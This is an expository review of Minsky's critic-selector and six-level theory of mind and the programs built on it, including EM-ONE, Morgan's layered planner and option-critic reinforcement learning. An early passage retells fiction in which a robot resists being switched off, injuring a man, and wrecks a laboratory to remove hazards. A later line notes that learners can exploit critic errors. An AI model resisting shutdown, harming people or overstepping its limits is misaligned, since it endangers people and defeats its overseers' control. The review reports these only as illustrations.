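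This repair would also work for the column of numbers, where progress means having fewer numbers left to add. But it gives up part of Minsky's original claim, because the supervisor now needs to know what each activity is supposed to change, even if it still doesn't need to know how to add, paint or walk. The system also has to use that knowledge. Robin's memory already includes a large collection of common-sense facts, but the robot has not used them because its settings give the lowest-level goals top priority. It fetches the paper properly only after Brian changes those settings.

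In the 2005 draft, Minsky answers the student in the road in much the same way. He says the accident would not happen if B represented the walk suitably. B could treat it as one extended act, "keep moving your legs till you've crossed that street", or as progress, "keep reducing the remaining distance". Minsky offers these as alternatives, but they would work differently if something went wrong. On a sheet of ice, a person's legs might keep moving while she got nowhere. The first would let this go on indefinitely, whereas the second would reveal that she was no longer getting closer.

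The measure of progress can mislead. A person who has to walk round a large table to reach a door may get further from the door before she gets closer, and a supervisor that allowed only steps towards the door would stop her. A measure that accounts for the table, such as the length of the shortest clear path, would avoid this, but choosing it takes more knowledge of the situation.

Robin's later troubles show that detecting a lack of progress doesn't always help. When the robot plays chess, it wastes several minutes analyzing a hopeless position some twenty moves ahead. One of its managers reports that the analysis is making no progress, but the report's priority is too low to have any effect. Later the B-brain detects that the chess has stopped, and adds a top-level goal of preventing anything from interfering with the game. Robin then spends its time imagining obstacles, and when Brian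 reaches for the off switch, it pushes him away and cuts his arm. The B-brain was right that the game had stopped, but its remedy ignored anything Brian might want besides chess. These episodes are fiction, so they are evidence of what Minsky thought could go wrong, not of how often it does.

### Six levels of mental activity

A student in the 2005 draft asks how many levels of supervision a person needs, since a C-brain could supervise the B-brain. Minsky answers with a model of six levels, which he develops in chapter 5 through a story about Joan. She is crossing a street to deliver a report when she hears a sound, turns her head and sees a car approaching quickly. Uneasy about being late, she sprints across. Later she remembers her injured knee, realises that she could have died if it had failed, and wonders what her friends would have thought of her.

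| Level | What it works with | Joan's example |
|---|---|---|
| Instinctive reactions | Inborn rules for reacting to events | She turns her head towards the sound |
| Learned reactions | Rules acquired since birth | She reacts to the car as a danger |
| Deliberative thinking | Possible actions and their predicted results | She compares crossing with going back |
| Reflective thinking | Records of recent thinking | She reconsiders her hasty decision |
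| Self-reflective thinking | Models of herself | She judges that it was reckless of her to risk injury to save a little time |
| Self-conscious reflection | Her ideals, and the views of people she cares about | She asks what her friends would have thought |

Deliberation adds a prediction to the if-then rules of the first two levels. If Joan crosses, she will arrive slightly earlier than if she goes back, but she may be hurt. She can compare these results before she moves.

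Longer plans are much harder to compare. Minsky points out that a plan of twenty steps with two choices at each step has about a million possible paths (2²⁰, or 1,048,576). Searching forwards from the start and backwards from the goal, ten steps each way, reduces this to 2 × 2¹⁰, or 2,048 paths, if the backward search also has only two choices at each step. Deciding to search from both ends is a decision about how to deliberate. In his outline of the model, Minsky assigns such decisions to the reflective level, where Joan chooses how to make her choices.

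Reflection should also respond to wrong predictions, plans that met obstacles, and failures to find needed knowledge. Minsky imagines Joan reviewing her decision to run. She had judged that being late was worse than the risk of being hit, because cars seldom hit people. But her knee had made her less agile, so she should have changed her priorities.

A B-brain that knew nothing about the outside world could not have reached this conclusion. It might have detected that Joan decided quickly or hardly considered going back, but quick decisions are often right. To recognize that this one was wrong, it would have needed to know that an injured knee would slow her down and that running more slowly would make her more likely to be hit. Joan's reflective level can use such knowledge because, in Minsky's model, processes at one level may use resources at other levels. The upper levels are therefore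 less isolated than the B-brain of 1986 and have much of the knowledge it lacked.

A disadvantage of this sharing is that a mistake in a shared resource can affect both a decision and its review. If Joan wrongly believed that her knee had healed, she might decide to run and later approve of the decision.

### Whether the levels are distinct

Minsky has several imaginary critics question this scheme. One of them, a psychologist, cannot find clear distinctions between the levels. She asks whether reflecting on your thoughts is just deliberating about your deliberations, and whether self-reflection is just one kind of reflection. She suspects that all the upper levels use the same techniques.

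Minsky agrees that the boundaries are indistinct. Even a simple deliberation may include a thought about one's own use of time, such as "I have already spent too much time on it". Earlier in the chapter, he concedes part of the psychologist's point by arguing that reflection could use some of the same processes as deliberation. This is how he explains why adding one more layer could make such a large difference. The new layer would need few new techniques, because it could apply existing ones to the brain's own recent activity.

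A philosopher then asks why anyone should distinguish the levels, since "No theory should have more parts than it needs." Minsky replies that looking for the simplest theory has worked very well in physics but has held psychology back. Older theories explained how certain animals behaved in very simple environments, but could not explain how people think about themselves without any outward behaviour. He argues that a theory known to be incomplete should leave room for parts it may need later. He adds that brains start with fairly distinct clumps of cells, which later form so many connections that any levels become blurred. Dividing a brain exactly would be as futile as drawing sharp borders between the seven seas, and people will need different divisions for different purposes.

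This is a good reason not to insist on a very simple theory, but it doesn't show why there should be six levels instead of four or nine. Minsky's more general argument for levels also supports having some layers without showing how many. In chapter 4 he says that a system whose parts have too few connections will have limited abilities, while in a system with too many, each change will disrupt too many processes. A system could balance these by starting with fairly separate layers and then adding connections between them.

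A better defence of the levels is that they need different information, even if they use the same techniques. Minsky describes a child, Carol, who fails to build something with blocks. Carol could conclude from a record of her attempts that she had worked in too small a space. She would also need a model of herself to conclude that she is someone who should plan further ahead. A designer could build the first ability without the second, which is a practical reason to distinguish reflection from self-reflection. The argument is weaker for self-conscious reflection, which could be self-reflection with a model of her friends added.

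### What a mind can record about itself

All the reflective levels depend on records. Because signals take time to travel, Minsky concludes that one part of a brain can have, at most, some information about what another part was doing in the recent past. He also holds that a typical resource works internally, in ways that other resources cannot detect.

The student wonders whether a thing that describes itself is a paradox. Minsky answers that a system would fail if it tried to describe all its details as they happened, but could succeed by going through a series of views, each showing a different aspect. He doesn't explain why the first approach would fail, but one reason is fairly clear. Describing is also something the system does, so a complete description would have to cover the act of describing, and there would always be more to add.

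Minsky also thinks that a single description of everything would be too complex to use. *The Self*, a partial draft of chapter 9 (Minsky, 2005), compares self-knowledge to finding out why a car won't start. A stuck key calls for a model of mechanical parts, a missing spark for a model of electrical circuits, and an empty tank for a model of fuel and combustion. People likewise use different models of themselves and each other for different purposes. In Minsky's example, Charles finds that his friend Joan undervalues herself at work and overrates herself socially. When he revises his description of her social behaviour to cover her work as well, it no longer describes her social behaviour as reliably, so he keeps two models. A mind with several models of itself has to choose among them, and if it chooses the wrong one, it may misdiagnose a problem.

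Minsky also argues that when one resource inspects another, it may change the other's state and corrupt the evidence. In one of his dialogues, a computer called HAL suggests that human short-term memory is so small that people who review their recent thoughts have to overwrite them with records of the reviewing. HAL avoids this because its designers gave it a way to store snapshots of its entire state and examine them later.

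So a machine could avoid much of the disturbance by inspecting copies, though it would still be looking at the past. HAL also says that interpreting the snapshots is so tedious that it slows its thinking, and that it does this only when it senses that it has not been thinking well. The machine therefore needs a sign of trouble that is easier to detect, and B's simple patterns might be good enough. If B detected repetition while A was adding the column, it could leave A running and examine the last few snapshots. It would find 39, 38 and 37 numbers left to add and have no reason to interrupt, provided it knew to check that count.

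Even a complete record may not be enough to diagnose a failure. In Minsky's chapters for the novel, Brian installs a censor to stop Robin from injuring people, and Robin wrecks the laboratory by removing everything that might hurt someone. The censor did not use the large amount of information about human affairs in Robin's memory. Brian has a trace of the whole episode, but it is too complicated for him to work out why.

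## Programs built with hand-written critics

Brian's robot was fictional, but Singh, one of Minsky's students, wrote a program whose critics could search a trace of earlier thinking for the cause of a failure. His thesis, *EM-ONE* (2005), describes the program as a first implementation of the model in *The Emotion Machine*. Minsky supervised the thesis, and the program takes its name and much of its structure from his book, so it clearly descends from his work.

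Singh says that his original inspiration for the program was Gerald Sussman's MIT thesis on debugging. Sussman's program HACKER (1973) adapted old solutions to new problems and used a library of critics to repair the resulting faults. One critic dealt with plans in which a later step undoes an earlier one. Sussman called for a large catalogue of such critics, but nobody made one. Singh also mentions an earlier precursor, a 1960 paper by Newell, Shaw and Simon that described something quite like a B-brain twenty-six years before *The Society of Mind*. It used two copies of the General Problem Solver. One worked on ordinary problems, and the other modified the first one's knowledge so that its operations interfered with each other less.

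### How EM-ONE's critics work

A critic in EM-ONE is a rule with a pattern and, usually, an action. The pattern can refer to four stores: the current situation, a library of stories, the hypotheses under consideration, and a record of what the critics have done. If every part of the pattern matches, the program carries out the action, which may add a fact, start a movement, call other critics, or rewrite one of them. Some critics have no action and count against a hypothesis.

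Singh named his critics by a formula that gives the layer, the symptom, the suspected fault and the repair. For example, one reflective critic responds when an action has not had its expected effect (the symptom). It attributes this to a neglected precondition (the fault) and adds a check to the critic responsible (the repair). This critic is diagnostic in Minsky's full sense, but many others go straight from symptom to repair. EM-ONE has no separate selectors, because a critic can switch the program to another method by calling other critics.

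The critics contain little knowledge about the world. Most of that is in the stories, which Singh wrote by hand. In one story, a robot named Green wants a stick and sees that another robot, Pink, is holding it. Green grasps the stick, Pink comes to believe that Green wants it, and Pink lets go. Labels mark which event caused which. From this one story EM-ONE can extract three rough rules:

- If you want to hold an object, try to grasp it.
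- If you grasp an object, others may infer that you want it.
- If someone knows you want what they are holding, they may release it.

To use a story, a critic finds one that resembles the present situation and substitutes the present robots and objects.

Singh preferred stories to general rules for several reasons. Commonsense rules nearly always have exceptions, and a story preserves some of the circumstances in which its lesson held. A story also connects events with someone's goals, and describing one episode is easier than listing every condition its outcome depended on. However, a single story may itself describe an exception. Marking the causes by hand reduces this risk, but the writer has then already done part of the generalising.

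EM-ONE has three working layers of critics. Reactive critics propose actions by comparing the situation with the stories. Deliberative critics then work in rounds, building short imagined stories about what an action would lead to or why another robot did something. In each round, some critics look for faults in the imagined stories, such as a conflict with what the robot can see or an outcome that affects nobody's goals. The program keeps the stories with the fewest criticisms, and other critics extend them. Because this search can reach wrong conclusions and miss correct ones, Singh added reflective critics to find its mistakes. He also described self-reflective, self-conscious and "self-ideals" layers, but did not program them.

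### The trace and the root metacritic

Whenever a critic runs, EM-ONE records which critic called it, which facts it added or removed, and which stories it used. Reflective critics can therefore check whether any of the critics behind a wrong prediction used a particular story. If none did, and the story describes something the action requires, a plausible explanation for the mistake is that the program failed to use knowledge it already had. Because every layer uses the same notation, reflective critics can process the content of earlier thinking, unlike the B-brain of 1986, which received signals it could not interpret.

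Metacritics choose which other critics run. One of them responds when several actions are possible and none is clearly best, and it calls critics that reject actions with unacceptable consequences. Singh compares the whole set to an expert system about AI methods.

The metacritics and the other critics form a tree. On every cycle, after the robot senses the world and before it acts, a root metacritic that Singh named "meta" calls each available metacritic in turn. The program goes through the tree depth-first, from left to right, finishing each branch before it starts the next. If a critic's pattern does not match, the program skips everything below it.

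The program runs the matching metacritics in the order their author arranged them, whereas the policies in Minsky's draft would require it to pick just one. In the usual arrangement, it reacts first, then deliberates about the proposed action, and reflects only if something goes wrong, with nothing supervising the root. Other arrangements are possible. Singh describes a program that deliberates before any problem arises as one that worries, and a program that switches off its upper layers is purely reactive.

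### Two robots build a table

Singh demonstrated EM-ONE with a story set in a simulated world of sticks and boards. Its characters, Green and Pink, each have one arm with a magnetic hand. Green wants a table and can see a board with two sticks already attached as legs. The table below lists the main critic in each of the ten scenes, with its name put into plain English.

| Scene | Main critic | Result |
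|---|---|---|
| 1 | No action proposed: reformulate the goal | Green's goal becomes a board with four sticks attached |
| 2 | Situation differs from goal: propose an action by analogy | Green decides to attach a third stick |
| 3 | Action failed, precondition neglected: add a check | Green's attempt fails, and EM-ONE finds a reason |
| 4 | No known method after reflection: propose a social method | Green calls for help |
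| 5 | Special observation: act reflexively | Pink turns towards Green |
| 6 | Unknown motivation: deliberate about it | Pink misreads Green's intention and starts to remove a leg |
| 7 | Partner not helping: complain | Green says "No!" |
| 8 | Partner did not infer the goal: communicate it | Green tries to attach the stick again while Pink watches |
| 9 | Inference failed: deliberate again | Pink infers the real goal and lifts the board |
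| 10 | Action failed earlier, conditions have changed: try again | Green attaches the stick |

In scene 2, EM-ONE predicts three possible results of attaching the stick. The stick might become a leg, Green might no longer be holding it, or Pink might pull it off again. Deliberative critics reject the second result as irrelevant to Green's goals and the third because Pink is too far away. The remaining result is a success, so Green goes ahead.

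The attempt fails because there is too little room under the board. A metacritic detects the difference between the prediction and the result and calls a reflective critic. The reflective critic finds a story in which a stick has to fit beneath a board before anyone can attach it, and the trace shows that none of the critics involved in the prediction had used it. The reflective critic then adds a check based on this story to the metacritic that assesses predictions. When EM-ONE deliberates again, the new check rules the action out in advance. The program has changed itself to use a story that Singh had already written, without discovering anything new about sticks.

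Green cannot hold up the board and insert the stick with one arm, so it needs Pink. EM-ONE adopts a joint plan in which Pink lifts the board and Green attaches the stick. One deliberative critic infers that Green wants Pink to know what it is supposed to do. A second detects that Pink does not know this and repairs the plan by adding a cry of "Help!". The repaired plan relies on Pink to work out the rest.

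Pink was looking elsewhere during Green's attempt, so when it turns round it sees only that Green is holding a stick. The metacritic for unknown motivations starts deliberation, which leaves two explanations at the top of the list with the same number of criticisms. Green may be taking the table apart or putting it together. EM-ONE takes the first in the list, that Green is taking the table apart, and stores this wrong explanation as Pink's belief. Another metacritic then has Pink help with Green's supposed plan, and Pink begins to detach a leg.

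The evidence fitted both explanations equally well, so more deliberation would not have helped Pink. Pink needed to wait, look again or ask. A critic that detected the tie could have prompted any of these, but no critic in the scenario does so.

EM-ONE handles a similar uncertainty much better in the next scene, where Green has to explain why Pink is pulling at the leg. Pink might want to take the table apart, or might only want to hold a stick, and again no explanation is clearly best. Pink is not helping under any of the explanations, so a metacritic has Green say "No!" without choosing between them. Acting on what the remaining explanations have in common is safer than picking one arbitrarily.

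Two reflective critics then act. The first finds in the trace that Green assumed Pink would infer the plan and later concluded that Pink had not. It also finds a story, again one that EM-ONE had not used, in which a robot fails to infer its partner's goal because it did not see the partner act. So it adds a check for future plans. The second has Green carry out a step of the plan where Pink can see it, and with this extra evidence Pink reaches the right explanation. The repair changes Green's thinking, but nothing in the scenario changes how Pink treats a tie, so Pink could make the same mistake the next time it sees too little.

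### How much one scenario can show

In 2004, Singh and colleagues admitted that many of their critics were still only English statements. The thesis implements many of these, which is progress on the question of whether "problem type" can mean something definite. The same critics run in several scenes, sometimes for both robots. For example, the critic for unknown motivations triggers both Pink's wrong inference about Green and Green's inference about Pink.

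However, EM-ONE did not perform the whole story by itself. Singh built a separate network of critics for each scene. He entered the starting state by hand, using part of what the simulator reported and part of what remained from earlier scenes, including the trace. He also passed each network's actions to the simulator by hand. He wrote the critics and stories for this particular scenario and says he did not intend the networks to be general.

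This matters most for the metacritics, because their job is to choose among many ways to think. A network built for one scene contains few wrong choices, and the right unused story is easier to find in a small library. Suppose the library had twenty stories about what can stop a stick from attaching, including wet surfaces and broken joints. The reflective critic that Singh prints would accept any of them that the earlier prediction had not used, because its pattern does not test whether the requirement was unmet. If it chose the story about wet surfaces, it would add a check that the dry stick would pass, and Green might fail again.

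Singh lists twenty more critics that he had not yet implemented. One would recognise that the program had credited the wrong action for a result, and another that a problem had solved itself while the program was still planning. These are useful ideas, but many require the program to know what caused an event, which is often the difficult part.

### Singh's proposals for testing EM-ONE

Singh called evaluation a high priority for future work. His three proposals for it included comparing individual critics by substituting one for another in the same task, such as predicting what will happen next, and testing the program with different sets of layers. A researcher could run the program with only its reactive layer, then add deliberation, and then add reflection. Singh expected each addition to help, with the benefit of reflection appearing in the long run.

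His third proposal was a large catalogue of everyday scenarios, with credit for handling small changes to them. He reproduces nine that he, Minsky and Aaron Sloman had published in 2004, about a person who wants a box from a high shelf. In the easiest, the ladder is already in place. In another, someone asks the person why he is climbing, and he should answer "To get the box" or something similar, because "To get to the top of the ladder" would be true but inappropriate. Later the person has to build a ladder from rungs and rails, refuse to climb it because the rungs are loose, and explain why.

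Removing layers would be the most direct test of whether supervision helps. For the test to be fair, the person who writes the reflective critics should not know the test problems, since otherwise the critics may encode the answers. Reflection also gives the program another attempt after a failure, so the version without reflection should get the same number of attempts or the same amount of time.

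### The danger of too many or too few critics

Singh also considered systems with very large numbers of critics that call one another. He forecast "manic, confusing explosions" when too many critics fire and depressive inactivity when too few do. The system might also drift into problems unrelated to its main goals. Minsky had described people with too many or too few active critics, and Singh added that the number could swing by itself as critics activate one another.

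A modest change in how readily critics activate each other could determine whether activity overwhelms such a system or dies out. Suppose ten critics are active, and each activates an average of 1.2 others before its own problem is solved and it falls silent. After ten rounds, about 62 critics will be active (10 × 1.2¹⁰). If the average is 0.8 instead, only about one will be.

As a remedy, Singh proposed that the metacritics should aim mainly to reduce the number of critics that could apply. Calling a critic temporarily increases that number, but solving the problem reduces it. He thought a larger system would also need new critics whose only task was to prevent wild swings. In a footnote, he speculated that faults in such critics cause some human mood disorders, and called this a naive theory. He could not test any of this in EM-ONE because each of its networks handled only one short scene.

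### Morgan's program learns about its own planning

After Singh died in 2006, Bo Morgan, who had built much of EM-ONE's simulated world, continued the work. His 2009 paper describes Funk2, a programming language for tracing a large critic-selector system. His thesis, *A Substrate for Accountable Layered Systems* (2013), presents a fuller program that implements the bottom four of Minsky's six layers and adds a "super-reflective" layer, which plans how the reflective layer should plan. Morgan dedicated the thesis to Singh, and Minsky was one of its readers, so the program's connection to Minsky's theory is as clear as EM-ONE's.

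The program automatically records everything it does, including its analysis of earlier records, so mistakes in reflection leave evidence just as mistakes in action do. It learns from experience in each planning layer, in parallel with carrying out its plan, so learning does not slow the plan down. A person supplies the initial plans as simple English sentences. The program began with about a hundred of these and can adapt them by analogy, for example by replacing "cube" with "pyramid".

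Morgan illustrates this with a robot arm whose goal is to have one block on top of another. The reflective layer has its own goal of avoiding failed plans. Its first plan for how to plan is to find a recently learned plan and carry it out. The most recent is "stack a cube on a pyramid", but the cube falls off onto the table. The program learns the physical lesson that a block dropped on a pyramid ends up on the table. It also learns that looking for a recent plan can lead to failure when it has this kind of goal. So it switches to looking for an old plan, finds "stack a pyramid on a cube", and succeeds.

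Morgan's program goes further than EM-ONE by learning for itself when a way of planning is likely to fail, whereas Singh wrote the critics that decide when to change method. But the lesson it learns in this example is poor, because age was the only difference between the plans that the reflective layer could use. The first plan failed because pyramids have pointed tops, not because of its age, and the oldest plan just happened to be the right one. Morgan acknowledges that the program would eventually have reached that plan without reflection, by working through them all. He kept the example simple on purpose, and suggests that plans could instead be organised by goal or place.

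Morgan's evaluation covers the growth of the program's stores of knowledge, the time it takes to interpret plans, and the speed it gains by running on several processors. He argues that the running time grows only linearly as reflective layers are added, so a fifth layer would add roughly as much time as a fourth did. If each new layer multiplied the work instead, a program with many layers would be too slow to use. These measurements don't show how much the reflective layers help, and finding that out would still require Singh's test of removing layers.

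### Later uses of Minsky's scheme

In the 2010s, Max Talanov and Alexander Toschev designed software to handle incident reports in computer support. Their design also descends from Minsky's work, since it uses critics, selectors and Ways to Think by name. Computer support suits the scheme quite well, because the same types of problem recur and staff can usually tell whether a diagnosis was right.

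Chuma, Otsuka and Sato (2026), by contrast, had already developed VaCoAl, an associative memory, which finds records by their content, before they mapped Minsky's six layers onto it in the preprint *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind*. They argue that the step from deliberation to reflection needs no new machinery, because an operation that takes apart the memory's records about the world can also take apart records of its own reasoning.

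The operation depends on XOR, which compares two strings of bits and gives 1 wherever they differ. Suppose the role "chosen method" has the code 1010 and the value "planning" has the code 0011. The memory first shifts the value's code. If the shift moves each bit one place to the left and the first bit to the end, 0011 becomes 0110. XOR with 1010 then gives 1100, which is the stored record. To find out which method the system chose, the memory applies XOR to 1100 and 1010, gets 0110, and reverses the shift to recover 0011. Real records are far longer, and each combines many such pairs, so the memory also has to remove interference between the pairs.

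If a system also stored its rejected options this way, it could later recover exactly what it had considered. That would be valuable to a reflective critic, which in EM-ONE relies on the trace for this information. But Chuma and colleagues say they have not built the Reflective layer, and they report no experiment on introspection. They have instead demonstrated reasoning about the outside world. A software version of VaCoAl searched a network of about 470,000 teacher-student links and traced the academic ancestry of 64 winners of the Fields Medal, a mathematics prize, back as far as 57 generations.

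They also identify a conflict between keeping an exact record and assigning credit. The memory can repair every collision between records, but then it recovers everything exactly and gives every path the same score. Or it can tolerate small collisions, so that its confidence falls a little with each step. If confidence is 0.98 per step, a path of three steps scores about 0.94 and one of ten steps about 0.82. The memory can then prefer direct routes, but it recovers its own reasoning only approximately. A preference for short routes is also only a rough form of credit, because a longer route is sometimes better if it avoids a mistake.

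The preprint leaves for future work a control loop that would decide when to introspect, which is what critics do in Minsky's model. VaCoAl therefore has no critics yet, though it might supply a good trace for them to read. The memory existed before the mapping and did not change because of it, so this is an acknowledged parallel.

### Soar, meta-management and the metacognitive loop

When Soar reaches an impasse, it opens a subgoal to resolve it and applies its full reasoning ability to that subgoal. If EM-ONE had treated the tie between Pink's two explanations as an impasse, the tie could have triggered a search for more evidence. Singh describes Soar's impasses as a small, built-in set of reflective critics. He argues that Soar has so few because they cover only the ways its basic rule system can get stuck, while EM-ONE's trace allows a new critic for any mistake that leaves a recognisable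 pattern. However, somebody has to think of each new critic, whereas Soar's impasses apply to any task without extra work. Soar comes from Newell's line of research, which goes back to GPS, and Minsky cites it as other people's work. Soar's impasses and Minsky's critics are best seen as similar ideas reached independently, although Minsky's critics also owe something to GPS.

Meta-management is a mind's control of its own goals and thinking by a separate set of processes within it. Luc Beaudoin, a student of Aaron Sloman at the University of Birmingham, introduced the term and developed the idea theoretically in his 1994 thesis. Sloman's later architecture, H-CogAff, has reactive, deliberative and meta-managerial levels, which he used to distinguish states such as emotions, moods and attitudes. Singh took the name "meta-managerial critics" from this work, and his EM-ONE draws on both H-CogAff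 and Minsky's ideas. He found Minsky's and Sloman's designs so similar that he sometimes called them the "Minsky-Sloman Architecture". The similarity does not show that Beaudoin or Sloman took the idea from Minsky. By 2004 Sloman and Minsky were writing together, so their contributions to later work would be hard to separate.

Michael Anderson and Don Perlis developed the metacognitive loop in the 2000s. It gives a program expectations about its own performance. The program notes when an expectation fails, assesses what kind of failure it is, and guides itself towards a response. In one set of experiments, reinforcement-learning programs learned to collect rewards in a small grid, and the experimenters then changed the rewards. After severe changes, programs with a very simple critic, which could respond to repeated failures by discarding what they had learned and starting again, performed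 better than ordinary programs, which had to unlearn their old habits step by step. Starting again would be wasteful after a slight change, so the benefit depends on assessing the failure correctly. The loop resembles a critic paired with a selector, but it grew out of Perlis's work on logics that can tolerate contradictions, so Anderson and Perlis more likely arrived at the design independently than took it from Minsky.

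## Learned critics and selectors in reinforcement learning

Singh had to devise each critic in EM-ONE himself. Reinforcement learning can avoid this, because a program can learn from rewards how well it is doing and when to change what it is doing. But the critics and selectors it learns do less than Minsky's, and learned switching often fails.

### How a value critic learns

*Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983) described a system that learned to push a cart so that the pole hinged to it stayed balanced. Its only feedback was a failure signal when the pole fell too far or the cart reached the end of its track. The push that caused the failure might have come many steps earlier.

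The system had two learning units. One, now called the actor, chose the pushes. The other, the value critic, learned to predict how well things would go from each situation. When a push led to a situation with a worse prediction, the critic could give the actor feedback without waiting for the pole to fall.

In modern notation, this feedback is an error signal:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the critic's estimate for the current state, r is the reward the program then receives, and V(s′) is the estimate for the next state. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a cleaning robot is in a hallway with an estimated value of 5. It picks up litter, for a reward of 1, and enters a kitchen with an estimated value of 6. If the discount is 0.9, the error signal is 1 + 0.9 × 6 − 5 = 1.4.

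The move went better than expected, so the actor becomes more likely to make it again from the hallway. The critic also raises its estimate of the hallway's value, from 5 to 5.14 if it moves a tenth of the way towards the new evidence.

Sutton (1988) traces this way of learning to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which used the difference between its evaluations of two successive positions to modify the earlier one. Newell doubted that a program could learn from the result of a whole game. Samuel's method is one answer, since the program gets some information from every move.

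But the error signal doesn't show what kind of problem the program has met. Suppose the robot leaves the hallway, receives no reward, and ends up in a position worth only 4. The signal is 0 + 0.9 × 4 − 5 = −1.4, whether a chair blocked its path, a wheel slipped, or someone had already cleaned the room. The robot should go around the chair if one blocked its path, slow down if a wheel slipped, or move to another room if this one was already clean, but the signal only makes the last action less likely. A diagnostic critic would distinguish the cases and call for a different method in each.

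The actor can partly make up for this. If the robot's sensors detect the chair or the slipping wheel, training may teach the actor a suitable response to each, so the system behaves as if it had diagnosed the problem. However, the actor usually has to encounter each kind of trouble many times to learn this, and it can also learn to exploit the critic's mistakes.

The value critic also has a different history from Minsky's critics. Bernard Widrow and two colleagues wrote about "learning with a critic" in 1973, and Barto and Sutton's research began with A. Harry Klopf's ideas about reinforcement in neurons. Barto, Sutton and Watkins later explained the method in terms of dynamic programming, a mathematical technique for planning sequences of decisions. Reinforcement learning does owe something to Minsky's earlier work. Sutton and Barto's textbook cites his 1961 paper *Steps Toward Artificial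 Intelligence* for its discussion of the credit-assignment problem.

### Managers that learn to set tasks

An actor that chooses one small action at a time still faces Minsky's objection that random trials take far too long to find a long sequence of dependent steps. In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1992) proposed a hierarchy in which high-level managers learn to set tasks for sub-managers, which learn to carry them out.

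Suppose a manager responsible for a maze orders its sub-manager to reach the north-east quarter. The sub-manager doesn't know at first what the order means, so it tries various moves and gets a reward when it happens to reach that quarter. It eventually learns to carry out the order, while the manager learns which orders lead to the goal.

Dayan and Hinton call one of their main principles "reward hiding". A sub-manager is rewarded for obeying, even if the goal is somewhere else, and gets no reward if it disobeys and reaches the goal by accident. This separates two failures that would look the same under a single reward. If the sub-manager reached the north-east quarter as ordered and the goal was not there, the order was wrong, but if it never arrived, it carried out the order badly. The system learns from each failure at the level responsible, although no part of it describes what went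 wrong.

In a simple maze, the hierarchy explored more efficiently than standard Q-learning, which learns a value for each action in each state and has no managers. The managers resemble selectors because they set the lower levels' goals. Like Minsky's Thirst, they need no information about how the lower levels achieve those goals. But Dayan and Hinton modeled the hierarchy on feudal estates, which suggests that they reached this arrangement independently of Minsky.

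### Options and how a program learns to end them

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave learned skills a more general definition. An option has three parts:

- the states in which the program may start it;
- a policy, which specifies how likely the program is to take each action in each state while the option is running;
- a stopping rule, which gives the probability that the option ends in each state.

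Examples of options include picking up an object and going to lunch. A second policy, the policy over options, chooses which option to start, then has no effect until that option ends and it chooses again.

The policy over options does part of what a selector does, since it switches the system from one skill to another. The skills are usually ways of acting, whereas Minsky's Ways to Think also include ways of reasoning. Sutton and colleagues present options as an extension of the usual notion of action in reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely that they arrived at the idea independently than that they took it from Minsky.

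*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) presents a method that learns the options' policies, their stopping rules and the policy over options together. The designer only has to specify the number of options.

The method learns when an option should stop by comparing the option's value with the average value of choosing again. Suppose that in the cleaning robot's current state, sweeping is worth 4 and recharging, its only other option, is worth 6. The policy over options would choose sweeping a quarter of the time and recharging three-quarters, so choosing again is worth 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 6 = 5.5.

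| Option now running | Its value | Value of choosing again | Advantage of continuing | Effect on its stopping probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeping | 4 | 5.5 | −1.5 | Rises |
| Recharging | 6 | 5.5 | +0.5 | Falls |

If the robot is sweeping and has a 20 per cent chance of stopping, the expected value is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 5.5 = 4.3. Raising that chance to 40 per cent raises the expected value to 4.6. The method makes many small adjustments of this kind as the robot gains experience.

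The comparison can end an unpromising activity, as one of Minsky's critics would, but it shows only that something else is worth more, not whether the battery is low, the brush is worn or the floor is already clean.

Bacon and colleagues tested the method in a simulated building with four rooms. After a thousand attempts, they moved the goal from a doorway to a random place in one of the rooms. On average over 350 runs, the option-critic program recovered faster than two programs without options. Its options also tended to stop near doorways, although nobody had programmed them to. It did better than an earlier program without options in three of four video games. The paper does not cite Minsky.

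### Why learned switching collapses

An option is only useful if it lasts for more than one step and the program has other options to switch to. Option-critic often loses one of these features in training. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) explains that the options may shrink until each lasts for a single action, or one option may grow to cover the whole task. Either way, the program becomes an ordinary reinforcement learner.

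The stopping rule helps explain the shrinking. Suppose the policy over options always chooses the most valuable option, so choosing again is worth 6. Sweeping has an advantage of −2, and recharging 0. No option can be worth more than the best one, so no advantage is positive, and the stopping probabilities can rise but never fall.

Bacon and colleagues expected this because, in theory, a program can solve any such task optimally by choosing a single action at each step. In their video-game experiments, they added 0.01 to every advantage. This would give recharging an advantage of +0.01, just enough to make the robot less likely to stop.

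An option can also take over because it was lucky early in training. According to *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020), the stopping rule tends to suppress a worse option before the program has explored it properly. If the robot's first few attempts at sweeping go badly, it soon stops trying and never learns how well sweeping could work. The paper also describes a third failure, in which several options become so similar that choosing between them makes little difference.

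Harb, Bacon and two colleagues generalized the 0.01 margin in *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017). Their method subtracts a "deliberation cost" from the reward whenever the program switches options. In the simplest form, the program adds this cost to the advantage of continuing. With a cost of 0.2, an option worth 5.4 would continue even if choosing again were worth 5.5, because its adjusted advantage is −0.1 + 0.2 = +0.1. Sweeping would still become more likely to stop, because its adjusted advantage is −1.5 + 0.2 = −1.3.

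A large cost can lead to the opposite failure. If it were 2, sweeping would have an adjusted advantage of +0.5 and become less likely to stop, even though recharging is much better. So a designer has to choose a cost that suits the task, which is similar to Singh's problem of preventing both explosions of critics and inactivity. A single number may not suit every part of a task. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such methods, reports that it is still unclear what makes a good division into skills or which problems benefit from one.

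Liu and Jing (2026) go further in *When Do Options Help?* and argue that option-critic's learned stopping rule contributes nothing. If the rule and the policy over options use the same values, the rule stops the option at every step. In option-critic, the policy over options sometimes explores by trying an option that seems worse, but the stopping rule does not allow for this and can prevent it. They describe cases in which the lost reward grows in proportion to the number of steps, but would grow only with the logarithm of that number if the program always stopped and chose again. When they forced the program to stop at every step, adding options helped as much as before.

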